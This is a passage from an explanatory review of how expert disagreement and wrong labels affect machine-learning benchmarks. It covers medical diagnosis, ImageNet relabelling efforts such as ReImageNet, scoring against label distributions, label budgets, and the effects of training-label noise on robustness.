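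The experts also had trouble with atypia, for which an individual expert's first diagnosis matched the panel's final one only 80% of the time. Across all 240 cases, they agreed unanimously on 180 before their discussions. Elmore and colleagues point out that tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant and that the diagnostic boundaries are imposed on it.

Personal thresholds cannot fully explain the disagreement over atypia, because pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, which tests a new way of imaging tissue, cites figures showing that pathologists who reread biopsies repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and 53% of atypia cases. A pathologist's second reading of atypia seems to match the first about as often as an ordinary reading matches the expert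 panel's, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies.

Agreement is also low outside breast pathology. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression and 0.085 for clinicians identifying pneumonia from written X-ray reports. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that even the usual gold standard in dermatology, examining tissue under a microscope, reaches only moderate agreement.

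When experts disagree enough about a label, nobody can reliably match it. If specialists are evenly split between two diagnoses for a kind of image, a new specialist will match the recorded diagnosis about half the time, as would someone choosing between the two at random. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes this argument about AI evaluation in general. Experts can reach high accuracy only if the reference answers are nearly certain, and otherwise may do little or no better than random labelling. "Expert-level" accuracy on a test with very uncertain answers may therefore not distinguish a model with expert skill from one that guesses at random.

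### Ways to settle a label

The cheapest reference standard is one expert's judgement, which does not show how other experts would have answered. In the retinopathy study, each specialist working alone found between 74% and 82% of the photographs that the panel graded as moderate or worse. Someone who built a benchmark from one specialist's labels would miss at least 18% of these cases without being able to tell.

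A single source of labels can also make a program seem more accurate than it is. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* describes a program that recognised maceration, the softening of skin by moisture around a wound, much better than the weaker human readers did. One explanation it offers is that the program had learned from a single set of reference labels, while the people had learned from different teachers and patients. A program that has learned one expert's thresholds has an advantage over other experts on any test that uses them.

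Majority voting corrects most slips if they are independent. If each of three readers has a 10% chance of slipping on an image, at least two of them slip together only 2.8% of the time. Errors are not independent, however, when a lesion is hard for every reader to see. The majority vote of the three retina specialists identified 88.1% of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse disease. The other 25 were identified only through discussion, and the majority had graded 22 of them as showing no disease at all. Volkov and colleagues write that voting reduces random errors but does not remove annotators' systematic biases. They cite a finding that a single expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels when the categories are hard to tell apart.

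Labels that miss small lesions can hide real improvements in a network. Krause and colleagues trained their network on photographs of increasing resolution. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less at the lowest resolution and about seven at the highest. They measured performance by the probability that the network gives a diseased photograph a higher score than a healthy one. For mild or worse disease, this rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when they used the grades from the discussion, but only slightly when they used the specialists' majority vote. Sharper images probably helped the network find small lesions that the majority had missed, and reporting them counted as an error under the majority's labels.

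Voting also gives every labeller equal weight. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) compares it with a method by Dawid and Skene that estimates how reliable each labeller is. The method computes the probability of each possible answer for each image from the current reliability estimates, then uses those probabilities to update its estimates of how often each labeller confuses one answer with another, and repeats both steps. Because these estimates depend on how well labellers agree with each other, the method will underrate a labeller who avoids a mistake that most of the others tend to make.

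Sylolypavan and colleagues used a cruder form of weighting, which left some consultants out. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254 (1 is perfect) when predicting whether patients would die or leave the unit alive. Using only the consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well raised the score to 0.438. This suggests that a vote among people who apply different rules may produce labels that don't follow any rule, but it is weak evidence for this method because both scores are low and the study had only 60 training records.

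Discussion until agreement is the best of these methods at catching slips, since an expert who noticed the lesion can show it to the others. But the final labels don't show how much argument they required. The experts in Elmore and colleagues' study agreed on one diagnosis for each of the 240 cases, including the 60 on which they had first disagreed. For 17 of those 60, the panel's diagnosis differed from the one that the participating pathologists gave most often, and another panel might well have agreed with the participants. Machine learning studies also use such labels. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, for example, relies on consensus diagnoses by three experts for 240 biopsy slides.

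A panel's labels can also bias a comparison between a program and doctors if the same doctors helped set those labels. In Krause and colleagues' study, the three retina specialists helped set the grades used to score their own first readings, while the program's readings did not count towards those grades. A fairer method leaves out one doctor at a time and scores both that doctor and the program against the others. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this method with SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs that patients took themselves. Three dermatologists had reviewed 716 of its cases, but all three considered the photographs good enough to judge in only 318. The public data do not clearly separate the three opinions, and the researchers could reconstruct them for only 78 of those cases. The dermatologists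 gave more diagnoses per case and were less confident in these 78 than in the 240 that had to be dropped, so the comparison covers unusually disputed cases.

Labels based on a later outcome, such as a biopsy result, the time of discharge or the patient's death, usually still involve some opinion. A pathologist has to read the biopsy, and doctors decide when to discharge a patient. Doctors take biopsies mainly when something looks suspicious, so patients with this label differ from those without it. An outcome can also measure something slightly different from what the expert was judging. For example, a patient who arrives in intensive care close to death and recovers under treatment was still correctly rated as severely ill on arrival.

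A patient's later outcome may not show whether the original diagnosis was correct. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten British and Irish cases in which a breast biopsy was originally reported as atypia, but a local group of pathologists could not agree on the diagnosis. Surgeons later removed more tissue from each patient, and it was benign. The next mammogram was also normal. These results don't show whether the first samples contained atypia, because the biopsy may have removed all of it and most atypia never becomes cancer. Thirteen specialists therefore reviewed the slides again, so the label still depended on expert opinion.

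Biopsies also cannot reveal overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have harmed the patient. *Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, explains that this differs from a false positive because the tissue meets the pathological criteria for disease. A program that finds many such cases scores well against biopsy labels, and further examination of the tissue would not reveal a problem.

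### One corrected label or the whole spread of answers

All these procedures end with one label per image, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Those who seek a corrected label treat most disagreement as a fault in the data. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to flag suspicious images in six dermatology test sets and asked several dermatologists to confirm the problems. They then removed irrelevant images and near-duplicates, and estimated how many labels were wrong. The review *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes inconsistency among experts as "systematic noise" that needs correcting.

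There are good reasons to hold this position. A patient either has pneumonia or does not, and the doctor must decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. Many disagreements disappear when people look again or settle on a definition, as the retina specialists found. In the wound study, readers with more relevant education and enough self-confidence agreed with each other more. If education reduces disagreement, lack of skill probably caused at least part of it.

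The opposing view comes largely from research on language, where people often disagree about the meaning or tone of a sentence. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who studied crowd annotation, called it a myth that every item has one true label. They treat disagreement as information about the item, the categories and the instructions. The computational linguist Barbara Plank prefers the term "human label variation" because "noise" implies that there is a single correct answer. On this view, storing only the most common label discards some of the information that annotators were paid to provide. An image that all five dermatologists called melanoma would have the same label as one that only three did, although a doctor would want to treat the two patients differently.

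*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* argues that using a single label for each case can bias the choice of models. When experts disagree about a case, a model that gives the most common label a probability of 60% may describe the evidence accurately, but scoring against that label alone favours a model that gives it 99%.

Each side is right about different causes of disagreement. If a reader misses a microaneurysm, the mistake should be corrected rather than kept as a minority opinion. For a biopsy on the border of atypia, there may be no mistake to correct, and the panel's label hides that it could have gone either way. When the image lacks the necessary information, both kinds of record are useful. The later scan gives the true answer, and the spread of opinions gives a rough idea of how much anyone could have known from the photograph. Conflicting answers don't show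 why readers disagreed, so separating mistakes from other disagreements requires going back to the readers.

### Scoring against a distribution of labels

A benchmark that keeps the range of experts' answers needs a different way of scoring models. In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues observed that researchers had focused on handling noisy labels during training and had paid less attention to evaluating a model when experts disagree about the truth.

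Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected the data for such scores on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide and fall into ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. They paid 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to classify its 10,000 test images and obtained 511,400 answers, about 51 per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, stores the share of people who chose each class. Peterson and colleagues compare these shares with a network's probabilities by means of the cross-entropy:

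H = −Σ p(c) · ln q(c)

The cross-entropy for one image is −Σ p(c) ln q(c), summed over all ten classes, where p(c) is the share of people who chose class c and q(c) is the probability the network gives it. Lower values are better. Suppose 60% of people see a cat in a blurry picture and 40% see a dog. Network A gives 99% to cat and 1% to dog, and network B gives 60% to cat and 40% to dog. If the recorded label is "cat", both are correct by ordinary accuracy. Against the people's answers, A has a cross-entropy of 1.85 and B has 0.67, so B is clearly better. If "cat" is instead given a share of 100%, the values are 0.01 for A and 0.51 for B, which reverses the order.

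A simpler score, second-best accuracy, checks whether the network's second choice is also people's second choice. Ordinary accuracy treats confusing a cat with a dog the same as confusing it with a truck, though the first mistake is more reasonable.

Peterson and colleagues also trained eight types of network on the share of people who chose each label, and compared them with the same networks trained on single labels. Training on the shares raised accuracy, measured against single labels, from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less similar photographs, which included zebras labelled "horse". The gains were small but occurred for every network and every test set. This is good evidence that the minority answers contain information about the images, since pure noise would not have helped the networks match labels they had never seen.

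The shares are still imperfect measurements. With 51 answers, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 points. People were told to answer as quickly and accurately as possible, so some of the minority answers are probably slips. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution produces varied responses, and sharper photographs would have produced less variation. The problem is worse in medicine, because a case typically has only three to six readers, and each may name several possible diagnoses.

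*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for data of this kind and tests it on photographs of 419 skin conditions. Dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses, sometimes with ties. Earlier work had turned these rankings into one label by giving each condition a weight of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then adding up the weights.

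In one of their cases, six dermatologists assessed a skin lesion. The leading candidates were haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Three dermatologists ranked haemangioma first, one of them in a tie with melanoma, and another ranked it second. Melanoma received two first places, including the tie, two second places and one third place. If tied conditions each receive the full weight of their rank, haemangioma wins by 3.5 to 3.33. The benchmark would then record haemangioma as the correct diagnosis and omit melanoma.

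Instead of adding up the weights once, Stutz and colleagues treat the true probabilities of the conditions as unknown. They use a statistical model to draw many sets of probabilities that are compatible with the dermatologists' lists, and look up the most likely condition in each draw. A classifier receives credit for the share of draws in which its guesses include that condition:

adjusted accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1/M) · Σₘ 1[tᵢₘ ∈ Cᵢ]

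Here n is the number of cases and M is the number of draws per case (1,000 in the study). Cᵢ is the set of guesses for case i, and tᵢₘ is the most likely condition in draw m for that case. If each case has a single fixed label, every draw for that case gives the same t, and the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy.

For the disputed lesion, they compared two classifiers that each gave three possible diagnoses. Both included haemangioma, so both would count as correct under the single label, but only one included melanoma. Under one of their statistical models, the classifier that included melanoma counted as correct in 100% of the draws, and the one that left it out in 70%. Over the whole dataset, at least a quarter of the cases had a seriously uncertain top diagnosis. Single labels typically gave higher accuracies than the adjusted method, and one classifier's accuracy varied by up to four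 percentage points depending on the draw. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear.

The method replaces the choice of a label with assumptions about the dermatologists. Under a second statistical model, the classifier that left out melanoma received credit in 52% of the draws instead of 70%. Both models also include a number for how much to trust the dermatologists, and lowering it generally lowers the scores. Stutz and colleagues say the right value is unclear, so they report results for a range. They also distinguish between uncertainty from having too few opinions and uncertainty in the case itself. Asking a thousand dermatologists would remove the first kind, but if the photograph does not show which disease the patient has, their answers would remain divided.

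Single labels also affect programs that are meant to report their own uncertainty. One technique, conformal prediction, produces a list of possible diagnoses just long enough to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz and colleagues, 2023), lists adjusted to voted labels were supposed to contain the answer in 72% of cases, but fell short by 10% on average when the researchers checked them against the experts' full annotations. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) studies a similar problem on a collection of about 25,000 skin images. No study with several readers per image was publicly available for this collection, so the researchers simulated nine dermatologists. They assumed how often the dermatologists would confuse one disease with another, and their results depend on those rates being realistic.

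Collecting more answers does not remove bias caused by the way the question is asked. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) obtained at least 11 answers for each object in four well-known image datasets. They showed annotators a proposed class for each object, then repeated part of the work without the proposal. In some datasets, annotators chose the proposed class more often when they had seen it, but in a dataset of street scenes the effect was weak or absent. A statistical correction removed up to about half of the bias.

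## How wrong test labels change accuracy and rankings

Some of a benchmark's labels will be wrong, whichever procedure its makers use to choose them. These errors don't change the ranking of the models if they affect every model's accuracy equally. But a worse model can rank above a better one if its predictions match the incorrect labels more often.

### Measured accuracy when some labels are wrong

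Let e be the share of test items with a wrong label, and let a be a model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items. On a mislabelled item, the model earns a mark only if it gives the same wrong answer as the label. Let r be the share of mislabelled items on which it does so. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + e·r

Suppose 6% of the test labels are wrong. Model A is right on 95% of the correctly labelled items and never reproduces a wrong label, so its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.94, or 89.3%. Model B is right on 94% of the correctly labelled items but reproduces half of the wrong labels. Its measured accuracy is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.5, or 91.4%, about two points higher than A's. If A is as accurate on the mislabelled items as on the rest, its true accuracy is 95%. B's true accuracy can't be higher than 91.4%, because B answers at least half of the mislabelled items wrongly.

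How much copying does a reversal take? Let d be A's lead on the correctly labelled items, and let g be the difference between the two models' rates of reproducing wrong labels. A's measured lead is (1 − e)·d − e·g, so B overtakes A when

g > d · (1 − e) / e

If 6% of the labels are wrong and A's true lead is one point, B has to reproduce wrong labels about 16 percentage points more often than A to overtake it. With 12% wrong labels, seven points are enough. With only 0.5% wrong labels, B cannot overturn a one-point lead, because the difference would have to exceed 100 points, but it could still overturn a lead of a tenth of a point by reproducing wrong labels 20 points more often.

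Errors that have nothing to do with the models leave the order intact. Imagine that a software fault replaced 6% of ImageNet's labels with classes drawn at random from the 1,000. No model could anticipate these labels, so r would be close to zero for all of them, and every lead would shrink to 94% of its true size. With only two classes, r can't be zero, because a model that errs on a mislabelled item necessarily gives the recorded answer. If its error rate is the same on all items, r equals 1 − a, and the formula becomes

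measured accuracy = a(1 − 2e) + e

Models with true accuracies of 95% and 94% then score 89.6% and 88.7%. The smaller lead is easier to lose through sampling error, but the better model still scores higher on average as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

Label errors and model errors often have the same causes. The training set usually contains the same kinds of mistakes as the test set, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat". Some classes also look alike to both networks and untrained people. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can barely tell apart from the viper. Volkov and colleagues could identify the snake only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

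A wrong label can't change the accuracy ranking of two models that give the same answer on that item, because it affects both scores equally. It can change their ranking by F1, a score that is popular where one class is rare. F1 is twice the number of positive items a model correctly identifies, divided by the sum of the number of positive items and the number the model calls positive. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items, four of them positive. Two models agree on seven items, calling three positive and four negative. On the other three, only one of which is positive, the first model says "positive" and the second says "negative". The second model is therefore one item ahead in accuracy, whatever the labels of the other seven.

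The F1 ranking depends on where the remaining three positives are. If both models call them negative, the F1 scores are 0.20 and 0, and the first model ranks higher. If they are the three items that both models call positive, the scores are 0.80 and 0.86, and the second ranks higher. The researchers then examined real pairs of models on sets of 500 items. In about a fifth of the pairs, on average, either model could still have been ahead by 0.01 or more in F1 even when every item on which the two disagreed had its correct label. Someone who corrects only the disputed labels can therefore trust the accuracy ranking but not necessarily the F1 ranking.

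### Label errors in ten test sets

In 2021, most research on label noise concerned training sets, and people generally treated test labels as correct. Northcutt and colleagues looked for errors in the test sets of ten well-known image, text and audio datasets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a method called confident learning to pick out suspicious ones.

The method compares a network's class probabilities for each test item with the recorded labels to estimate how often items of one class carry the label of another, for example how many tigers are labeled "cheetah". The sum of these estimates is the expected number of errors. The method then flags that many items, choosing those where the network's probability for some other class most exceeds its probability for the recorded label.

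Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they reviewed only a sample. They could choose the recorded label, the network's alternative, both or neither. An item counted as an error unless at least three workers chose the recorded label. About half of the flagged items were errors by this rule, or at least 3.3% of labels on average across the ten sets. The share ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of some 50 million sketches.

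On ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images, and the workers confirmed 2,916. They agreed on a replacement label for only 1,428 of these. They judged that both labels fitted 597 images and that neither fitted 293, and they reached no majority on the other 598.

Northcutt and colleagues then scored 34 existing ImageNet networks on a cleaned test set, with the 1,428 labels corrected and the other 1,488 images removed. The ranking hardly changed. This is unsurprising given the formula, because the corrected images were only 2.9% of the cleaned set. At that rate, a network would have to reproduce wrong labels 33 percentage points more often than a rival to offset a one-point deficit in accuracy.

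On the 1,428 corrected images alone, the ranking of models nearly reversed. NASNet-large fell from first place on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. To see when this would affect a whole benchmark, the researchers gradually removed correctly labelled images. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the originally mislabelled images made up about 9% of the set. They concluded that people who choose a model by its test score may well pick the wrong one when the data is noisier than ImageNet's.

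The 1,428 images are a biased sample, however. A ResNet-50 supplied the probabilities used to flag them, and an image entered the set only if people preferred the alternative label that those probabilities suggested. This probably gave ResNet-50, which rose from 20th place to second, and its close relative ResNet-18 an advantage on the corrected labels. The same bias may affect the CIFAR-10 result, because the researchers flagged images with a network from the VGG family and then found that the smaller VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19. The experiment still shows that a reversal is possible, but the 9% threshold is less reliable because it assumes that additional errors would resemble the ones that a ResNet-50 caught.

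### ReImageNet

A fairer comparison requires people to look at every image, including those that no algorithm flags. Volkov and colleagues did this for ImageNet's validation set and published the result, ReImageNet, in August 2026. They trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, none of them a professional expert in the subject matter. Because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, the annotators worked on one group of related classes at a time, such as terriers. Before labelling a group, they studied its images and wrote down what each class contained. For example, the dictionary definition of the class "ear, spike" refers to ears of grain, but most of its images show corn on the cob.

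In each image, the annotators drew a box around every object and assigned it one or more classes. Software helped them find objects they might have missed. One program proposed up to five boxes, and another, OpenCLIP, listed the 20 classes it rated most likely, with example pictures. The annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions, and could mark an object as uncertain.

The team revised its instructions and class definitions during annotation, although it had expected to write the rules only once, because annotators kept finding cases that the rules did not cover, such as toy guns and faces in mirrors. At first, annotators had to label every visible object, so they zoomed in on socks a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from the surroundings. The labels therefore depended on how long each person looked, and the team changed the rule to cover only objects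 that a person notices at first sight.

A second pass through the images was still in progress at publication and uses suggestions from multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The group added these suggestions because of its earlier study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which relabelled 625 of the classes. When the annotators in that study reviewed images where GPT-4o's label differed from theirs, they adopted its label or added it to their own about half of the time. The group concluded that people and models together label images better than either does alone.

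In the full relabelling, 31,448 images show exactly one ImageNet class, 16,666 (33.3%) show several, and 1,886 (3.8%) show none. The recorded label is wrong for 2,763 of the single-class images, 1,387 of the multi-class images and, necessarily, all 1,886 images with no class. Together these make up the 12% of labels that are wrong.

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the images that show at least one valid class. Under the new labels, a prediction counts as correct if it matches any class the annotators assigned to the image.

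| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |
| EffNet-L2 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 |
| EffNetV2 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 |
| SigLIP2-g | matches images to text | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 |
| DINOv3 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 |
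| SigLIP2 | matches images to text | 85.82% | 88.43% | 2.61 |
| SigLIP | matches images to text | 84.87% | 87.86% | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 |

The top two and the bottom three keep their places, but the five models in between change order. EffNetV2 drops from third to fifth, and SigLIP2 climbs from sixth to fourth. These models differ by one or two points, about the gap at which the formula predicts reversals at this rate of wrong labels.

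The models that learned from ImageNet's own labels gain least, probably because they already got credit for reproducing wrong labels. The published accuracies put a lower limit on how often EVA-02, the most accurate network in the table, does this. EVA-02 matches the recorded label on about 43,940 of the scored images. It gives a valid answer on about 42,570 of the images whose recorded label is valid, so at most 42,570 of its matches are with valid labels. At least 1,370 must therefore be with wrong labels. There are 4,150 wrong labels among the scored images, so r is at least 33% for EVA-02. This supports the claim that accurate networks copy label errors, without relying on a ResNet-50's choice of images.

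Part of the gain for the other models comes from the more lenient scoring rule, since "wall clock" is now a correct answer for the barbershop photograph. To restore a single right answer per picture, Volkov and colleagues cut 38,628 pieces from the photographs, each containing one annotated object and as much background as possible. Of the eight models they tested on these pieces, out of the original ten, SigLIP2-g comes first with 78.9%, and EVA-02 falls to third with 77.8%. However, the networks trained on ImageNet learned from whole photographs, so they may just be worse at handling cut-outs.

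The suggestions shown to annotators are a more serious concern. OpenCLIP is the same kind of model as SigLIP, and the second pass shows annotators the predictions of multimodal language models. These two families gain most from the new labels. Volkov and colleagues hid which model each suggestion came from, but acknowledge that suggestions may influence annotators' decisions. Some of the gain could therefore come from annotators accepting plausible wrong answers that several models share. Labelling a sample without suggestions would show how much of the gain arises this way.

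### Why relabelling efforts disagree

ReImageNet follows earlier attempts to correct ImageNet, which give different answers. Volkov and colleagues compare ReImageNet with three corrections from 2020, two of which cover only part of the validation set. The percentages in the first three columns below are calculated from the image counts they report.

| Relabelling | Several valid classes | No valid class | Valid class present, but recorded label wrong | Accuracy of EVA-02 |
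|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL (50,000 images) | 14.9% | 6.3% | 9.1% | 91.4% |
| Multi-label annotations (20,000) | 18.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 96.3% |
| ImageNetMultiLabel (10,000) | 21.6% | 3.2% | 14.8% | 84.7% |
| ReImageNet (50,000) | 33.3% | 3.8% | 8.3% | 91.4% |

EVA-02 matches the original labels on 90.7% to 90.8% of the images in each of the three older sets, but its corrected accuracy varies by almost 12 points. This variation must therefore come from differences in the labels rather than the choice of images.

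Relabelling efforts produce different labels partly because they differ on which objects count. ReImageNet began by labelling everything visible, which helps explain why it finds several classes in twice as many images as ReaL. The efforts also define classes differently. Some ImageNet classes overlap, such as "bathtub" and "tub", and others have names that don't match their pictures. The older efforts kept the original class definitions, while ReImageNet rewrote many of them to fit the pictures, so a label can be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

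Researchers also define label errors differently. Northcutt and colleagues counted an image as an error if the workers thought that both labels fitted, whereas Volkov and colleagues accept a recorded label that names any object in the picture. This difference matters a great deal for the highest error rate in circulation, nearly 20% of ImageNet's validation labels. That figure comes from a second part of the 2021 study, in which experts examined images that the algorithm had not flagged, spending 67 seconds on each label compared with the Mechanical Turk workers' five. The experts found fault with the labels of 16% of these images, but in more than half of those cases the only fault was that another class also fitted.

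Even with similar labels, the same group can report different scores if it changes how it treats images without a valid class. In the study of 625 classes, Kisel and colleagues counted every prediction on such images, 4.3% of the total, as correct. In ReImageNet, they left such images out. Counting every prediction as correct raises accuracy most for models that had rarely matched the meaningless labels on these images. This probably explains part of the larger gains in the earlier study, which reached 10.8 points for one multimodal language model.

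ImageNet therefore has no single value of e. Whether correcting the labels changes a ranking depends on the corrected labels as well as the original ones, so a ranking is better supported if it holds under several independent relabellings than under just one. EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 by 11 to 18 points under all four sets of labels in the table.

### More items or better labels

Careful labelling is expensive. ReImageNet needed trained people to return to the same images repeatedly, and the same effort could have produced rough labels for many more photographs. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to spend a fixed budget of labels to get the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers on a task with two classes. The benchmark's maker can collect several labels per item and record the majority, or collect one label each for more items. Dorner and Hardt proved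 that one label per item is best when the budget is large enough.

A calculation with three labels per item shows why. If each label is correct with probability q = 0.8, independently of the others, a majority of three is correct with probability 0.896. As in the two-class formula above, wrong labels shrink the better classifier's expected lead by the factor 2q − 1. Single labels leave 60% of the lead and majority labels leave 79%, so voting makes the lead about 1.32 times as large. But the same budget pays for single labels on three times as many items, which reduces sampling error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, a bigger improvement. Voting with three labels never enlarges the lead by more than a factor of 1.5, whatever the value of q.

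This argument compares approximate limits on the chance of error, so it isn't a proof by itself. For large budgets, Dorner and Hardt's proof uses Cramér's theorem, a more exact result about rare events. For small budgets, they computed the probabilities directly for nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, lead and label quality, and one label per item was always best.

The result still holds when labels and classifiers share some errors, but it fails if the label errors favour the worse classifier strongly enough. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 100 items, and the better one is right on 60 of them. If 10% of the labels are wrong in both groups, the better classifier still scores higher, by 58 to 42. If instead 30% of the labels are wrong where the better classifier is right, and only 5% where the worse one is right, the worse classifier scores higher, by 56 to 44. A larger test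 set with one label per item would make this wrong ranking more likely. Taking the majority vote of nine labels per item would restore the correct order, at about 54 to 46, if the labellers err independently.

Dorner and Hardt also assume that each label is more likely to be right than wrong, and they define the correct answer as the one that a majority of all possible labellers would give. Their result therefore doesn't cover errors that most labellers share, such as overlooking the retinal disease that Krause and colleagues' specialists found only through discussion.

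Dorner and Hardt name other exceptions. Someone who needs the actual accuracy, such as a hospital estimating how many patients a program will misdiagnose, still needs good labels, because single noisy labels distort the figure even if they preserve the ranking. New items must also be cheap, like photographs from the web, so the approach doesn't suit breast biopsies. The proof covers only two classes, and they leave open whether several labels per item could be worthwhile for ImageNet, which has 1,000. They also suggest that a scheme such as collecting two labels, and a third only if the first two differ, might do better than either option.

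### Missing boxes and faulty answer keys

In object detection, a program must draw a box around every object in a picture. The most common label error is a missing box. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four well-known detection benchmarks, including COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and KITTI, a collection of street scenes. They found 40% more objects than the original labels contained for COCO and 60% more for KITTI. In COCO, missing boxes amounted to 44% of the original number of boxes, badly placed boxes to 21%, and boxes with the wrong class to only 0.7%. When a program correctly detects an unlabelled pedestrian, the benchmark counts a false alarm, so the program's measured precision is too low.

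Many of the missing objects are tiny, and KITTI's makers had deliberately marked some regions as not to be scored. Counting only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and that at least 80% of the annotators agreed on lowers the share of missing boxes to 7.3% on COCO and 2.4% on KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues report that the scores depend strongly on the quality of the labels, while the ranking of the programs stays largely the same. Experts who checked samples of the new labels found that between 4% and 12% of the visible objects were still missing.

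Benchmarks for language models usually have an answer key or an automatic check instead of labels, and these keys and checks contain errors too. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software, and tests are run on the result. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of the benchmark has this defect. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the official solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, just as an image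 classifier can be marked correct for reproducing a wrong label.

### Wrong labels in the training set

A wrong test label changes only a network's score, while a wrong training label can change the network itself, which correcting the test set does not repair. Large networks can learn their training labels perfectly, including the wrong ones, and often still do well on new photographs, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) show in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that this overfitting can make networks highly vulnerable to perturbed inputs.

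Their argument needs no assumption about how the classifier works. Suppose that a training photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and that a classifier has learned to answer "dog" for it. Any other cat photograph close enough to this one has an adversarial perturbation, because an attacker can change it into the mislabelled photograph. The classifier may answer correctly everywhere else, so its ordinary accuracy can be almost perfect, but its robust accuracy depends on how many photographs have a mislabelled neighbour.

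The theorem describes data that fall into a number of small clusters, each containing only one class. If the training set is large enough, every cluster will probably contain at least one mislabelled example, and then every input in every cluster is vulnerable. Let k be the number of clusters, and suppose for simplicity that they are equally common and cover all the data. If each training label is wrong with probability η, the required number of training examples is

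m ≥ (k / η) · ln(k / δ)

where δ is the accepted risk that some cluster escapes. For 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and a risk of 5%, this gives about 76,000 examples. Each cluster then contains between seven and eight mislabelled examples on average, and with 95% confidence none of them has zero. The classifier's robust accuracy is 0%, even though 99% of its training labels were right. More data makes this worse, because additional examples bring additional errors into every cluster.

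The perturbation has to be as large as the width of a cluster, which is the main reason for caution about applying the theory to real images. Two photographs of different cats generally differ by much more than 8/255 per pixel value, the usual limit on an attacker's changes, so an attacker can't turn one into the other. Sanyal and colleagues say that networks are much more vulnerable than memorised label errors alone would explain, and that removing the errors does not make a network robust. Still, in their experiments on artificial data and MNIST, networks that fitted noisy labels completely were more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which agrees with the theory.

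*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that uniformly random labelling errors do about as much damage as the worst errors an attacker could plant, given a slightly larger training set and slightly larger perturbations. The result applies to classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. Where the random errors fall matters little if there are enough of them to be nearly everywhere.

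Sanyal and colleagues found that networks trained on adversarial images failed to learn some of the mislabelled examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10, as well as some unusual but correctly labelled ones. Failing to learn the unusual examples partly explains why these networks tend to be less accurate on ordinary test images. If a test set contains the same kinds of label errors as the training set, the networks are also marked wrong when they don't repeat those errors, so the benchmark overstates how much adversarial training reduces their accuracy.

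## Wrong labels in tests of robustness to new kinds of images

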